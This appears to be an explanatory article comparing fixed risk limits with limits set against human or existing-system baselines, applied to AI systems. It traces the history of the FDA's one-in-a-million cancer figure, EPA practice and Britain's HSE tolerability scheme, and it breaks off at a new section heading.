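# Risk limits for AI: fixed numbers or multiples of ordinary human harm

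## What is the difference between a fixed risk limit and a limit set against human behaviour?

A risk limit caps how much harm an activity may do. Some limits are fixed numbers, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Others are comparisons, such as a rule that a new machine may go into service if it does no more harm than the people or older machines it replaces. Both kinds now appear in rules and proposals for artificial intelligence, and the same system can meet one and fail the other.

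Suppose an AI system checks prescriptions before a pharmacy hands them out, and it lets through a fatal mistake once in ten million checks, while pharmacists let one through in every million (these figures are invented). The system easily meets a standard of "no worse than a human", because it causes a tenth as many deaths per check. Suppose a regulator also sets a fixed limit of 50 deaths a year from this source. The system would meet that limit at 100 million checks a year, when it would cause about ten deaths, but would exceed it at a billion checks, when it would cause about 100, even though each check is as safe as before.

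The fixed cap can be the looser of the two limits. A much worse system, with one fatal mistake in every 100,000 checks, would fail the comparison with pharmacists by a factor of ten. But if it did a million checks a year, it would cause about ten deaths and stay well under the cap. Pharmacists themselves would exceed the cap if they did more than 50 million checks a year.

The cap of 50 deaths is a *fixed limit*, a number that doesn't change when other risks do. The comparison with pharmacists is a *baseline-relative limit*, which is set as a fraction or multiple of an existing harm rate. Here that rate is the *human baseline*, the rate at which people cause the same harm when they do the same task. "No worse than a human" sets the limit at one times the baseline, and a stricter regulator could set it at a half or a tenth.

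The baseline can also be a machine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good". Under this principle, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

Rules for self-driving vehicles include an example of each kind of limit. In Britain, the section of the Automated Vehicles Act headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to write principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a baseline-relative limit, and a fairly demanding one, because careful and competent drivers presumably crash less than the average driver. In June 2026, ministers opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on a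 draft of the principles.

The EU's technical rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, offer manufacturers an indicative number instead: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in every ten million hours. The number rests on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it began life as a baseline. It behaves differently from the British standard all the same. If human drivers became twice as safe over the next decade, the British standard would tighten without anyone touching it, while the European figure would stay at 10⁻⁷ until somebody amended it. (The EU rules are not purely of the fixed kind. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show no unreasonable risk in comparison with similar transport services.)

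### What a fixed limit applies to

A fixed limit can apply either to the risk to one person or to the risk to everybody. *Individual risk* is the chance that a given source kills or harms one specified person over a stated period. Risk assessors usually calculate it for an imaginary person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a resident who never leaves the house next to the chemical plant.

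The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out a widely used scheme for judging such risks in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The scheme divides them into three regions. The top region is unacceptable, and its lower edge is called the *intolerable limit*. An activity whose risk is above this limit may not go on, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. HSE sets the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society".

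The lowest region, which HSE calls broadly acceptable, covers risks of one in a million per year and below. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about one in a hundred per year, which is ten thousand times higher. Other writers use the term *de minimis level* for roughly the same idea, a risk so small that the regulator treats it as not worth attention, but HSE still requires employers to reduce even a tiny risk if they have a cheap and practical way to do so.

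The tolerable region lies between the two edges. A risk is tolerable if society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. The main duty in this region is to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*), even when it is already under the limit. (The closely related *ALARA* uses "achievable" instead of "practicable".) HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from the Court of Appeal, which held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An operator may stop adding precautions once the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A company that exposes the public to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year is under HSE's limit but may still be breaking the law.

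HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, and they cover only risks of death, but with that caution they can be applied to the prescription checker. A patient who collects one prescription a month faces a yearly risk of 1.2 in a million from the AI system, or 12 in a million from the pharmacists. Both risks are in the tolerable region, though the AI system's is just above the lower limit. The patient's risk is the same whether the system handles 100 million prescriptions nationally or a billion, so a limit on individual risk would not account for the number of prescriptions, which is what pushed deaths above the cap of 50.

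*Societal risk* is the chance of events that harm many people at once, stated for the whole population. Under HSE's separate criterion for it, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A site exactly on that line, with accidents of exactly 50 deaths, would kill one person per century on average. HSE estimates the individual risk of death from electricity at around one in a million per year, or about 60 deaths annually in a country of 60 million people. Comparing one site with a whole country isn't a fair match, but the gap is too wide for HSE to be reacting to average deaths. HSE treats many people dying in one accident as a different kind of event from a similar number dying separately.

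Those averages are examples of *expected harm*, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. Safety engineers usually measure risk this way, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers should, in the long run, state how much risk they will accept as probability times severity. Expected harm allows different kinds of risk to be added together, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people then counts the same as the certain death of one.

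A *harm budget* is the total expected harm, or the total chance of a stated harm, that an AI system is allowed to cause over a stated period or number of actions. If the cap of 50 deaths a year is the budget, the prescription checker uses it up after 500 million checks. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking the risk of an AI system continuously, divides a total budget among the system's datasets, hardware and models. The system can stay within the total even if one part exceeds its share, because another part may use less than its share.

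A budget can be fixed, such as fifty deaths a year, or baseline-relative, such as a tenth of the deaths that pharmacists would have caused on the same prescriptions. A baseline-relative budget grows with the amount of work. At a billion checks, pharmacists would cause 1,000 deaths, so the budget would be 100, which is exactly how many the AI system would cause.

### Ratios and differences

*Marginal risk* is easy to confuse with a baseline-relative limit. It is the risk with a new system minus the risk without it, whereas a baseline-relative limit compares risks by division. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, meaning the total. It lists several baselines that an AI developer might subtract: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or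 a competitor's model.

Two invented cases show how much the two calculations can differ. In the first, an AI system takes over sorting patients in an emergency department, where mistakes are often fatal. In the second, an AI system takes over running passenger lifts, which hardly ever kill anyone.

| Task | Deaths per million tasks, people | Deaths per million tasks, AI | Ratio | Marginal risk per million tasks |
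|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency patients | 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 10 extra deaths |
| Running lifts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.04 extra deaths |

A rule of "at most twice the human rate" allows the hospital system and blocks the lift system, while a rule of "at most one extra death per million tasks" does the reverse. The hospital system adds 250 times as many deaths per task as the lift system, but it would look safer to anyone who compared only their ratios to the human rate.

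This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms. Its example is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ratio also has some use, because it shows that the lift system is five times worse at its job than what it replaced, which the building's owner would surely want to know.

A limit on marginal risk is partly fixed and partly relative to a baseline. "No more than one extra death per million tasks" is a fixed number, but nobody can check it without first measuring the baseline. If people never cause a particular harm, a limit set as a multiple of the human baseline would permit no risk, because any multiple of zero is zero, whereas a limit on marginal risk would become a limit on total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly distinguishes dangers that AI makes worse,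 such as cyberattacks, from dangers that it would create, such as an AI system going rogue, and favours marginal risk for the first kind.

### Per what, and of what?

A risk figure is meaningful only with a unit and an event. Ziosi and colleagues give two figures from established industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The aviation number is 100,000 times smaller, but it applies to an hour rather than a year. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, it amounts to three in a million per year, about 33 times smaller than the nuclear number. Even then, the two are not directly comparable, because the aviation figure is for the failure of an aircraft, possibly with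 hundreds of people on board, and the nuclear figure is for a death.

The same trap lies in the most famous number of all. When American regulators speak of a one-in-a-million risk from a substance that causes cancer, they usually mean the chance of developing cancer over a whole lifetime. HSE's one in a million is the chance of dying in a single year. To compare them, spread the lifetime figure evenly over 70 years:

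1/1,000,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.000000014, or about 1.4 in 100 million per year.

HSE's figure is therefore about 70 times looser than the cancer figure of the same name. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 70 in a million, or 1 in 14,000, over 70 years.

The limits also count different events, which widens the gap further because many people who develop cancer do not die of it. If half the cases were fatal, HSE's figure would be 140 times looser in terms of deaths. A single regulator may also count different events for different purposes. When HSE advises on new housing near chemical plants, it starts from the chance that a hypothetical resident receives "a dangerous dose, or worse", and a dangerous dose is not always fatal.

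For AI, the natural unit is often the action or the task, and converting a risk per action into a yearly risk requires knowing the number of actions per year. The table gives the yearly risk to one person from "one in a million" in four different units. The person is exposed for 2,000 hours a year in the third row and to 5,000 actions a year in the fourth.

| "One in a million" per... | Risk over one year |
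|---|---|
| 70-year lifetime | about 1.4 in 100 million |
| year | 1 in a million |
| hour | about 1 in 500 |
| action | about 1 in 200 |

The risk in the last row is about 350,000 times the risk in the first. If a developer promised a "one-in-a-million" AI system without naming the unit, the risk could be far below HSE's broadly acceptable level or far above its intolerable limit for workers.

A *quantilizer* is a proposed AI agent whose risk limit is set against human behaviour instead of at a fixed number. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. The agent starts from the probabilities with which a trusted source, usually a human, would choose each possible action (the *base distribution*). It then ranks the actions by a stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of them. This limits expected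 harm to a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, at most ten times as much when *q* is a tenth. To express that limit as an amount of harm, somebody must first measure how much harm people do.

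## Where did the one-in-a-million cancer risk come from?

The most famous fixed limit, a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime, began as a specification for a laboratory test. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive a test for traces of a cancer-causing cattle drug in meat should be. It decided that the test should detect the amount it estimated would add a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Other agencies later used the same number for pesticides, factory fumes and toxic waste.

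FDA needed a number because the law made no exception for small risks. Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food laws in 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause applies even to tiny doses and weak carcinogens, and similar clauses cover colour additives and animal drugs. It could lead to bans that the public would not accept. Merrill (1978) recounts in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* that FDA announced the results of a laboratory study of the sweetener saccharin on 9 March 1977. FDA moved to ban saccharin, but Congress passed a law later that year to keep it on sale.

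Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised Americans not to buy any that year. The panic nearly ruined the cranberry industry and showed how badly regulators needed a definition of "safe". *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the one-in-a-million figure to the questions that followed. The Secretary's department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what levels, and the institute's director asked Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician there, how many laboratory animals it takes to establish that a substance is safe.

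Testing a practical number of animals can't rule out a very small cancer risk. If 100 rats eat a chemical all their lives and none gets a tumour, the true risk could still be about 3 in 100. Ruling out a risk above one in a million this way would take about three million rats. In 1961 Mantel and a colleague, Ray Bryan, proposed giving animals high doses instead, counting how many get cancer, and using the result to calculate a lower dose whose risk is too small to worry about.

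Mantel and Bryan then had to say how small that was, and for the purposes of discussion they chose 1 in 100 million. Mantel called the matching dose "virtually safe". Kelly reports that when Mantel was asked how he chose the figure, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat." But Mantel and Bryan's article was about how to do the calculation, and any small number would have served.

### From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million

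Farmers used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, to make cattle grow faster. In 1962 Congress added the DES Proviso, an exception to the Delaney Clause that let farmers give animals a carcinogenic drug as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. But as the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* points out, every test has a smallest amount it can detect, so "no residue" only meant "less than this test can find". A company with a crude test would pass more easily than a company with a sensitive one, so FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be.

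FDA published its proposal on 19 July 1973 in the Federal Register (1973), the US government's official journal. A company would feed its drug to laboratory animals at several doses and measure how steeply the cancer rate rose with the dose. It would then extend the line relating risk to dose down to a dose with negligible risk, and its test for meat would have to be sensitive enough to detect a residue at that level. As a precaution, FDA would use the lower end of the 90% confidence range for the slope, since a shallower line means the risk falls more slowly as the dose shrinks.

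FDA described the resulting dose as "an arbitrary but conservative level" and gave 1 in 100 million only as an example of the risk. It also planned to adjust for how likely people were to eat treated meat. If a drug treated a disease that at most 10% of animals caught, a consumer had at most a 10% chance of eating treated meat continuously. FDA could then use 1 in 10 million in the calculation and still leave the consumer with a true risk of 1 in 100 million.

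The final rule, on 22 February 1977, set the risk at 1 in a million, a hundred times looser than the earlier figure. A set of research notes, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), quotes FDA's reasons from the *Federal Register*. FDA called the new level "of insignificant public health concern" and noted that the average risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. This comparison understated FDA's case, because the cancer risk was for a lifetime. Over 70 years, the motor accident risk adds up to about 1 in 57, or about 17,500 times the cancer risk. Comparing FDA's two figures directly gives only 250 times. FDA cited the road deaths for reassurance and did not set its limit as a fraction of them.

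FDA proposed the rule again on 20 March 1979, with a fuller defence. Many commenters had thought 1 in 100 million needlessly strict, and outside suggestions ranged from that figure up to 1 in 20,000. FDA wanted to set the highest risk limit that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that people could use the drugs and additives that Congress had meant to allow. It admitted that choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 was difficult, and took the stricter figure out of caution.

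The Federal Register (1979) published the withdrawal of DES, the drug that prompted the rule, on 21 September 1979. FDA proposed the rule again in 1985 and made it final on 31 December 1987. FDA (2002) explained that it had never been able to conclude that no trace of a drug would remain in food, so the 1987 rule defined "no residue" as a concentration with a maximum lifetime cancer risk to the test animal of about 1 in a million.

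Another set of notes, *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* (2026), quotes the agency's claim of a "clear consensus" that risks of this size were insignificant. Commenters agreed less about larger risks, though some thought that 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might be insignificant too. The consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because FDA had been promoting the number for ten years by then and had probably caused some of the agreement.

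FDA has also kept the number while changing the rule around it. In 2002 it set out to drop the working definition of "no residue". In 2012 it changed other definitions to refer to the risk to people instead of test animals. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that this would let FDA consider drugs that cause cancer in animals but not in humans. Yet under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), FDA still calculates the residue that gives the test animal a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, and the eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (2026) shows that the regulation was still in effect in August 2026.

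### Why there had to be a cut-off

According to Crump's *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018), toxicologists before about 1960 treated cancer much like any other effect of a poison. They assumed that each substance had a threshold, a dose below which it did no harm. They found the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals, divided it by a safety factor, often 100, and called the result safe. Nobody had to choose an acceptable risk, because the risk below the threshold was assumed to be zero.

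In the 1970s scientists came to think that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer. If so, even a very small dose of a substance that causes mutations has some chance of causing the fatal one. The *linear no-threshold model* turns this idea into a formula:

extra risk = constant × dose

The linear no-threshold model assumes that the extra risk from a carcinogen is proportional to the dose, so any dose above zero adds some risk. A regulator who accepts the model must either ban the substance or decide how much risk to allow.

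Radiation experts had already been using a straight line of this sort. Wright and Peto (1969), in *An elementary theory leading to non-linear dose-risk relationships for radiation carcinogenesis*, explain that the data on leukaemia and cancer came from people who had received about 100 rads or more (the rad is an old unit of radiation dose), while radiation protection was concerned with about 1 rad a year. There was no established theory for estimating the risk at low doses from the data at high doses. The international body for radiological protection used a straight line, which it knew might overestimate the risk but thought was unlikely to underestimate it.

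For chemicals, regulators came to rely on a slightly more complicated formula, the linearized multistage model, which *Leukemia risk assessment of exposure to low-levels of benzene* (2024) still uses. It gives the lifetime chance of cancer at dose *d* as

P(d) = r + (1 − r)(1 − e^−(a₁d + a₂d² + …))

where *r* is the chance of cancer without the chemical and the *a*'s are constants that the analyst fits to the data. At high doses the squared and later terms can bend the curve upward. At very low doses they shrink much faster than the first term, and what remains is nearly a straight line with a slope set by *a₁*.

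The choice of curve matters at least as much as the choice of cut-off. Mantel and Bryan's original curve also had no threshold, but as the dose fell, the risk fell faster than it would on a straight line. Suppose a dose gives cancer to 1 in 100 animals. Cutting the dose tenfold reduces the risk to 1 in 1,000 on a straight line, but to about 1 in 2,300 on their curve. Cutting it tenfold again reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000 on the line and about 1 in 130,000 on the curve. The table shows how far the dose has to fall to reach three risk targets.

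| Target lifetime risk | Divide the dose by (Mantel and Bryan's curve) | Divide the dose by (straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 25 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 270 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1,900 | 1,000,000 |

A limit of 1 in a million on the straight line is about five times stricter than Mantel's 1 in 100 million on his own curve. The 1977 rule applied a limit of 1 in a million to the Mantel-Bryan curve. The 1987 rule kept that limit but drew a straight line to zero from a cautious estimate of the risk at the dose that gave 1% of animals cancer. With the figures in the table, the change would have cut the allowed dose by a factor of nearly 40.

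Critics dispute the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose. An article from the Cato Institute traces it to a genetics panel of the National Academy of Sciences, whose members believed that mutations from radiation were cumulative and irreparable, and questions whether the evidence supported them. If cells do repair small amounts of damage, the real risk at low doses could be far below the calculated one, or zero. FDA acknowledged this possibility for saccharin when it gave 1,200 cancer deaths a year as an upper limit and said the true number could be anywhere from zero to that. A one-in-a-million risk calculated this way is likewise a cautious upper estimate, unlike a death rate based on recorded deaths.

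### Out of a hat, or after long discussion?

Kelly's article is the usual source for the claim that the number has no basis. In 1991 Kelly searched the literature and telephoned federal and state agencies, the White House, two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others. No official at an agency that used the number could say where it came from. One person guessed it was the chance of being struck by lightning, another had assumed that people liked the sound of the phrase, and somebody at a federal agency told Kelly not to ask such questions.

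Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, gives a more orderly account. Rodricks was a scientist at FDA in the 1970s and remembers long discussions there about what to do with DES. Those discussions led Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer, to propose defining a safe dose of a carcinogen as one with a lifetime risk below 1 in a million.

The two accounts mostly concern different numbers. Mantel chose 1 in 100 million arbitrarily, and FDA's staff then gave reasons for changing it to 1 in a million. Kelly's survey is good evidence that officials had forgotten those reasons by 1991, but FDA had printed them in the Federal Register in 1979. Kelly also writes that the proposed rules drew only two comments, whereas FDA recalled "many comments" against the stricter figure. Perhaps Kelly counted only the replies to one request, but the claim that there was virtually no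 public debate looks too strong.

Rodricks's memoir also has weaknesses. It appeared four decades after the events, and its account doesn't fit easily with the 1977 rule. Rodricks links Hutt's proposal to the linear model, explaining that studies had shown the Mantel-Bryan method could not reliably give an upper limit on risk at low doses. Yet the 1977 rule still used the Mantel-Bryan method. Hutt had left by then, and FDA may have adopted the rest of the proposal first and the linear model later, or Rodricks may have combined two separate stages in his account.

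Neither account contains a calculation that yields 1 in a million. FDA had reasons for wanting a number lower than 1 in 10,000 and higher than 1 in 100 million, and it picked a round number in between. Whether this should count against the limit is a separate question.

### How a screening level became a target

FDA's number was the level below which it would stop asking questions about a residue. Kelly compares this to a traffic authority that can't measure whether a car is perfectly still and so treats anything under one mile per hour as stationary. Other agencies then mistook the figure for a maximum acceptable risk, like a speed limit. According to a former FDA lawyer whom Kelly consulted, people repeated the number so often that it came to seem like firm policy. Kelly separates the two uses a little too sharply, since FDA itself wrote of an "acceptable" level of risk in 1979, but agencies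 certainly came to use the number far beyond cattle drugs.

The one-in-a-million figure reached toxic waste through Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. EPA's 1986 manual recommended remedies that would bring the lifetime cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The National Contingency Plan of 1990, the regulation that governs these clean-ups, narrowed the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It made 1 in a million the "point of departure", which means that officials start there and may accept a higher risk for reasons particular to the site, in some circumstances even one above 1 in 10,000. An EPA lawyer who helped to draft the plan explained that a single strict number would have ruled out too many possible remedies before anyone had compared them.

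Kelly complains that many authorities aimed for the strict end anyway, at enormous cost. One set of proposed rules for waste incinerators would have cost $288 million for each case of cancer avoided, and the White House's budget office was unwilling to approve them. Kelly worked for a toxicology consultancy and was arguing for looser clean-up standards, so the examples Kelly chose may not be representative.

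Congress nearly made one in a million a legal limit around 1990, when it considered a bill that would have immediately closed any factory that caused an extra lifetime cancer risk that high. In *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000), John Graham, who founded Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis partly in reaction to the bill, said that a newborn American's risk of being killed by a falling aeroplane was four times as high.

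EPA had meanwhile made one in a million a goal for air pollution rather than a strict limit. In September 1989 it issued a rule on benzene, a carcinogen that escapes from chemical plants and fuel stores. Under the rule, EPA first decides whether the risk is acceptable, without considering cost. It presumes the risk is unacceptable if the most exposed person, breathing the air near the plant for 70 years, has a lifetime cancer risk above about 1 in 10,000. It then tries to bring the risk to 1 in a million or below for as many people as possible, taking cost and technical feasibility into account.

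This structure is much like HSE's three regions in Britain, but the numbers are much stricter. EPA's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, spread over 70 years, is about 1 in 700,000 per year, close to the level where HSE considers a risk of death broadly acceptable.

Congress endorsed the benzene approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990. It also required EPA to set a further standard if an industry's emissions still expose anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million after the standard controls are in place. The further standard need not bring the risk down to 1 in a million. EPA was still using the range in both fields in 2025. It treated about 1 in 10,000 as the presumptive ceiling when reviewing air rules, and it used 1 in a million in its screening tables for contaminated soil and water to decide which chemicals to examine further, which is very close to what FDA had in mind in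 1977.

Turner (2011) concludes that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 repealed the Delaney Clause's ban on certain cancer-causing pesticide residues in processed food and instead allowed a cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The Act applied the same limit to raw food, where the earlier law had permitted residues of carcinogenic pesticides, so it loosened the rule for processed food and tightened the rule for raw food.

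### What agencies did in practice

An agency's official risk limit may not match the level of risk at which it acts. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens to find the level of risk that had led agencies to act. They took the agencies' own estimates of risk before regulation from Federal Register notices and supporting documents, and compared them with what the agencies did. For each decision they looked for the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of cancers in the whole population, though many decisions lacked at least one of these.

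Agencies regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed person a risk above 4 in 1,000. With one exception at FDA, they took no action on risks below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the decision depended on how many people were at risk and on cost. Agencies never acted on individual risks below 1 in 10,000 when only a small population was exposed, but this threshold fell to 1 in a million when the whole country was exposed. Between the threshold that applied and the level above which they always acted, agencies regulated a chemical only if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved. The cost finding rests on only 23 chemicals.

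Kelly cites Travis and colleagues for the claim that the government's real standard was about 1 in 10,000, but that was its standard for small groups. A stricter standard for large groups makes sense because even a small risk to each person can cause many cancers in total. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk, one of them can be expected to get cancer over about 70 years. If 230 million people, roughly the American population at the time, each have a 1 in a million risk, about 230 can be expected to get cancer over the same period, or more than three a year.

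Before 1980, according to Travis and colleagues, the agencies generally agreed that 1 in a million was the level of risk to ignore, whatever the size of the population. They also rarely calculated risks. Quantitative estimates played a part in decisions on only eight chemicals between 1976 and 1980, but in 53 decisions between 1981 and 1985. The increase followed a Supreme Court ruling that the workplace safety agency must find a significant risk before it could regulate benzene. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007) credits the ruling with a major push towards such estimates. Most of the pattern that Travis and colleagues found therefore comes from the Reagan administration, and every case in which an agency let a risk pass because it was below the line dates from after 1983. Once agencies began to consider the number of people exposed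 as well as the risk to each person, they let some small groups bear a risk a hundred times higher than the one they had previously agreed to ignore.

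## How were the highest tolerable risks for workers and the public chosen?

Unlike America's one-in-a-million cancer figure, Britain's limits on the risk of death started from how often people died in dangerous trades. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 per year, about the risk that coalface miners and roofers already ran, and divided it by ten to get the limit for the public, 1 in 10,000. The scheme's lowest figure, one in a million per year, came from small everyday risks that people ignore, such as electrocution at home.

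### Targets in the chemical industry

Chemical companies set targets based on death records before the government did. Gibson explains in *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) rethought its approach to safety after one or two dangerous incidents. Plants had grown so large in the 1960s that the company could no longer rely on learning from accidents.

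ICI measured risk by the *fatal accident frequency rate*, the number of deaths in every 100 million hours of exposure. If 1,000 people each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years, they work 100 million hours in total, so the rate is the number of them the job will kill. The rate was 3 for staying at home, about 3.5 for the chemical industry, 40 for coal mining and 4,000 for rock climbing.

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at ICI, recommended that no single hazard should add more than about a tenth of the chemical industry's rate, and rounded the answer up to 0.4. Gibson's division then set a target of 2 for all the hazards of chemicals and processes together. It had noticed that these caused only about half of the risk to its employees, while falls and moving objects caused the rest. Gibson admits that the division reached the figure "subjectively". Its safety record was already good, and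 2 would be an improvement on it. In yearly terms, the target is

2 ÷ 100,000,000 × 2,500 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per year.

Kletz's figure for a single hazard comes to 1 in 100,000 per year. Both were fixed numbers derived from existing death rates, like the EU's figure for automated vehicles. But if a plant could not reach the target at a sensible cost, ICI could accept the higher risk until better technology became available.

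Gibson had much less evidence for setting a limit for the public, because industrial accidents killed so few people outside the workforce. He suggested that a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 "ought to cause little public concern" and asked the audience for other views. For a person exposed all year round, that range equals an annual risk of about 1 in 11 million to 1 in 570,000, which includes one in a million.

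Some people in the industry distrusted such figures. In *The Principle of Acceptable Risk*, Gadian spoke as the medical officer of two companies, one of them a Manchester dye maker whose older workers were still developing bladder cancer from exposures decades earlier. Gadian thought a hazard at work was acceptable if it was about as common as the hazards of everyday life, provided that the company took every precaution, treated the victims and compensated them, but that a doctor pressed for an exact percentage would only be guessing. This is a baseline-relative limit without a number, and a regulator would have found it hard to enforce.

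### From the coalface to the public

In 1983, a study group on risk assessment at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, proposed numbers for general use. The group thought that imposing a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death on somebody was unacceptable. It thought a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 might be bearable if the person knew about it and got some benefit from it, and if everything reasonable had been done to reduce it. It also thought that very few people would spend their own money to reduce a yearly risk of one in a million. These were judgements about what people would put up with, and they include the top and bottom figures of the later British scheme.

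The scheme came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public could argue with them. HSE did so in February 1988. By July, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. HSE revised the document in 1992, after Michael Barnes had examined it at the inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point.

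HSE began with a ladder of familiar risks:

| Yearly risk of death | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | People who climb rocks alone for five hours every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups in risky industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Everybody, from traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Workers in the very safest parts of industry |
| 1 in a million | Everybody, from gas fires and explosions at home |
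| 1 in 10 million | Everybody, from lightning |

To set the limit for workers, HSE looked for the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, coalface miners and roofers all faced risks near 1 in 1,000 per year, though gaps in the statistics made this figure rough. Fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks, but HSE treated them as exceptions and set the limit at 1 in 1,000 per year.

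HSE therefore took the number from death records, but it had to choose which workers' deaths to look at. The limit would have been higher if HSE had included fishermen, and far lower if it had used the average worker. About 2 in 100,000 British employees died in accidents at work in 1981, and the limit is nearly 50 times that. Miners' acceptance of their risk is also doubtful evidence that it is tolerable, because a miner in a pit village may have had few other jobs to choose from.

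HSE derived the limit for the public from the limit for workers. Workers know something about the risks of their jobs and have some choice about taking them, whereas a plant's neighbours have no such choice and include people who are especially vulnerable. HSE thought it "seems clear" that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000 per year. It gave no reason for choosing ten. The legal dose limits for radiation at the time, 50 units for workers and 5 for the public, also differed by a factor of ten, so HSE may have chosen the ratio because it was familiar. HSE added that the result "as it happens" matched the average risk of dying in traffic. It offered this only as a comparison, though later readers could easily mistake it for the source of the limit.

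To set the lowest threshold in the scheme, HSE asked at what level of risk it would be unreasonable to spend more money on safety. It chose one in a million per year because this adds very little to the ordinary risks of life and doesn't change how people behave. The figure resembles the American cancer figure mostly because both are round numbers, since HSE's reasoning didn't involve cattle drugs or laboratory rats.

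Barnes wanted stricter limits, including an average risk to workers at a plant of no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE replied that an average depends on whom the company counts. This is a good objection, since a plant could halve its average by including enough office staff, without making any welder safer. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public near such a plant. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could meet it.

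Most decisions in the British scheme concern risks between the limits, where ALARP applies. How much an employer must spend depends on how high the risk is. Just under the upper limit, HSE expects an employer to pay for even a small improvement unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At lower risks, the same improvement justifies less spending, and near one in a million it may justify none. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals, applies the same idea to what a company must demonstrate. If the risk is broadly acceptable, the company can usually show that it follows up-to-date good practice, but in the middle region it must make a case specific to its site. Above the upper limit, it must act "almost irrespective of cost".

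In 2001 HSE extended the framework from nuclear power to all the work it regulates. HSE says in the preface to the 2001 document that it built on the nuclear one, and it kept the same three numbers. By then the limit for workers no longer reflected the conditions it was based on, because British work as a whole had become much safer since the miners' and roofers' deaths were recorded.

### The American 1 in 1,000

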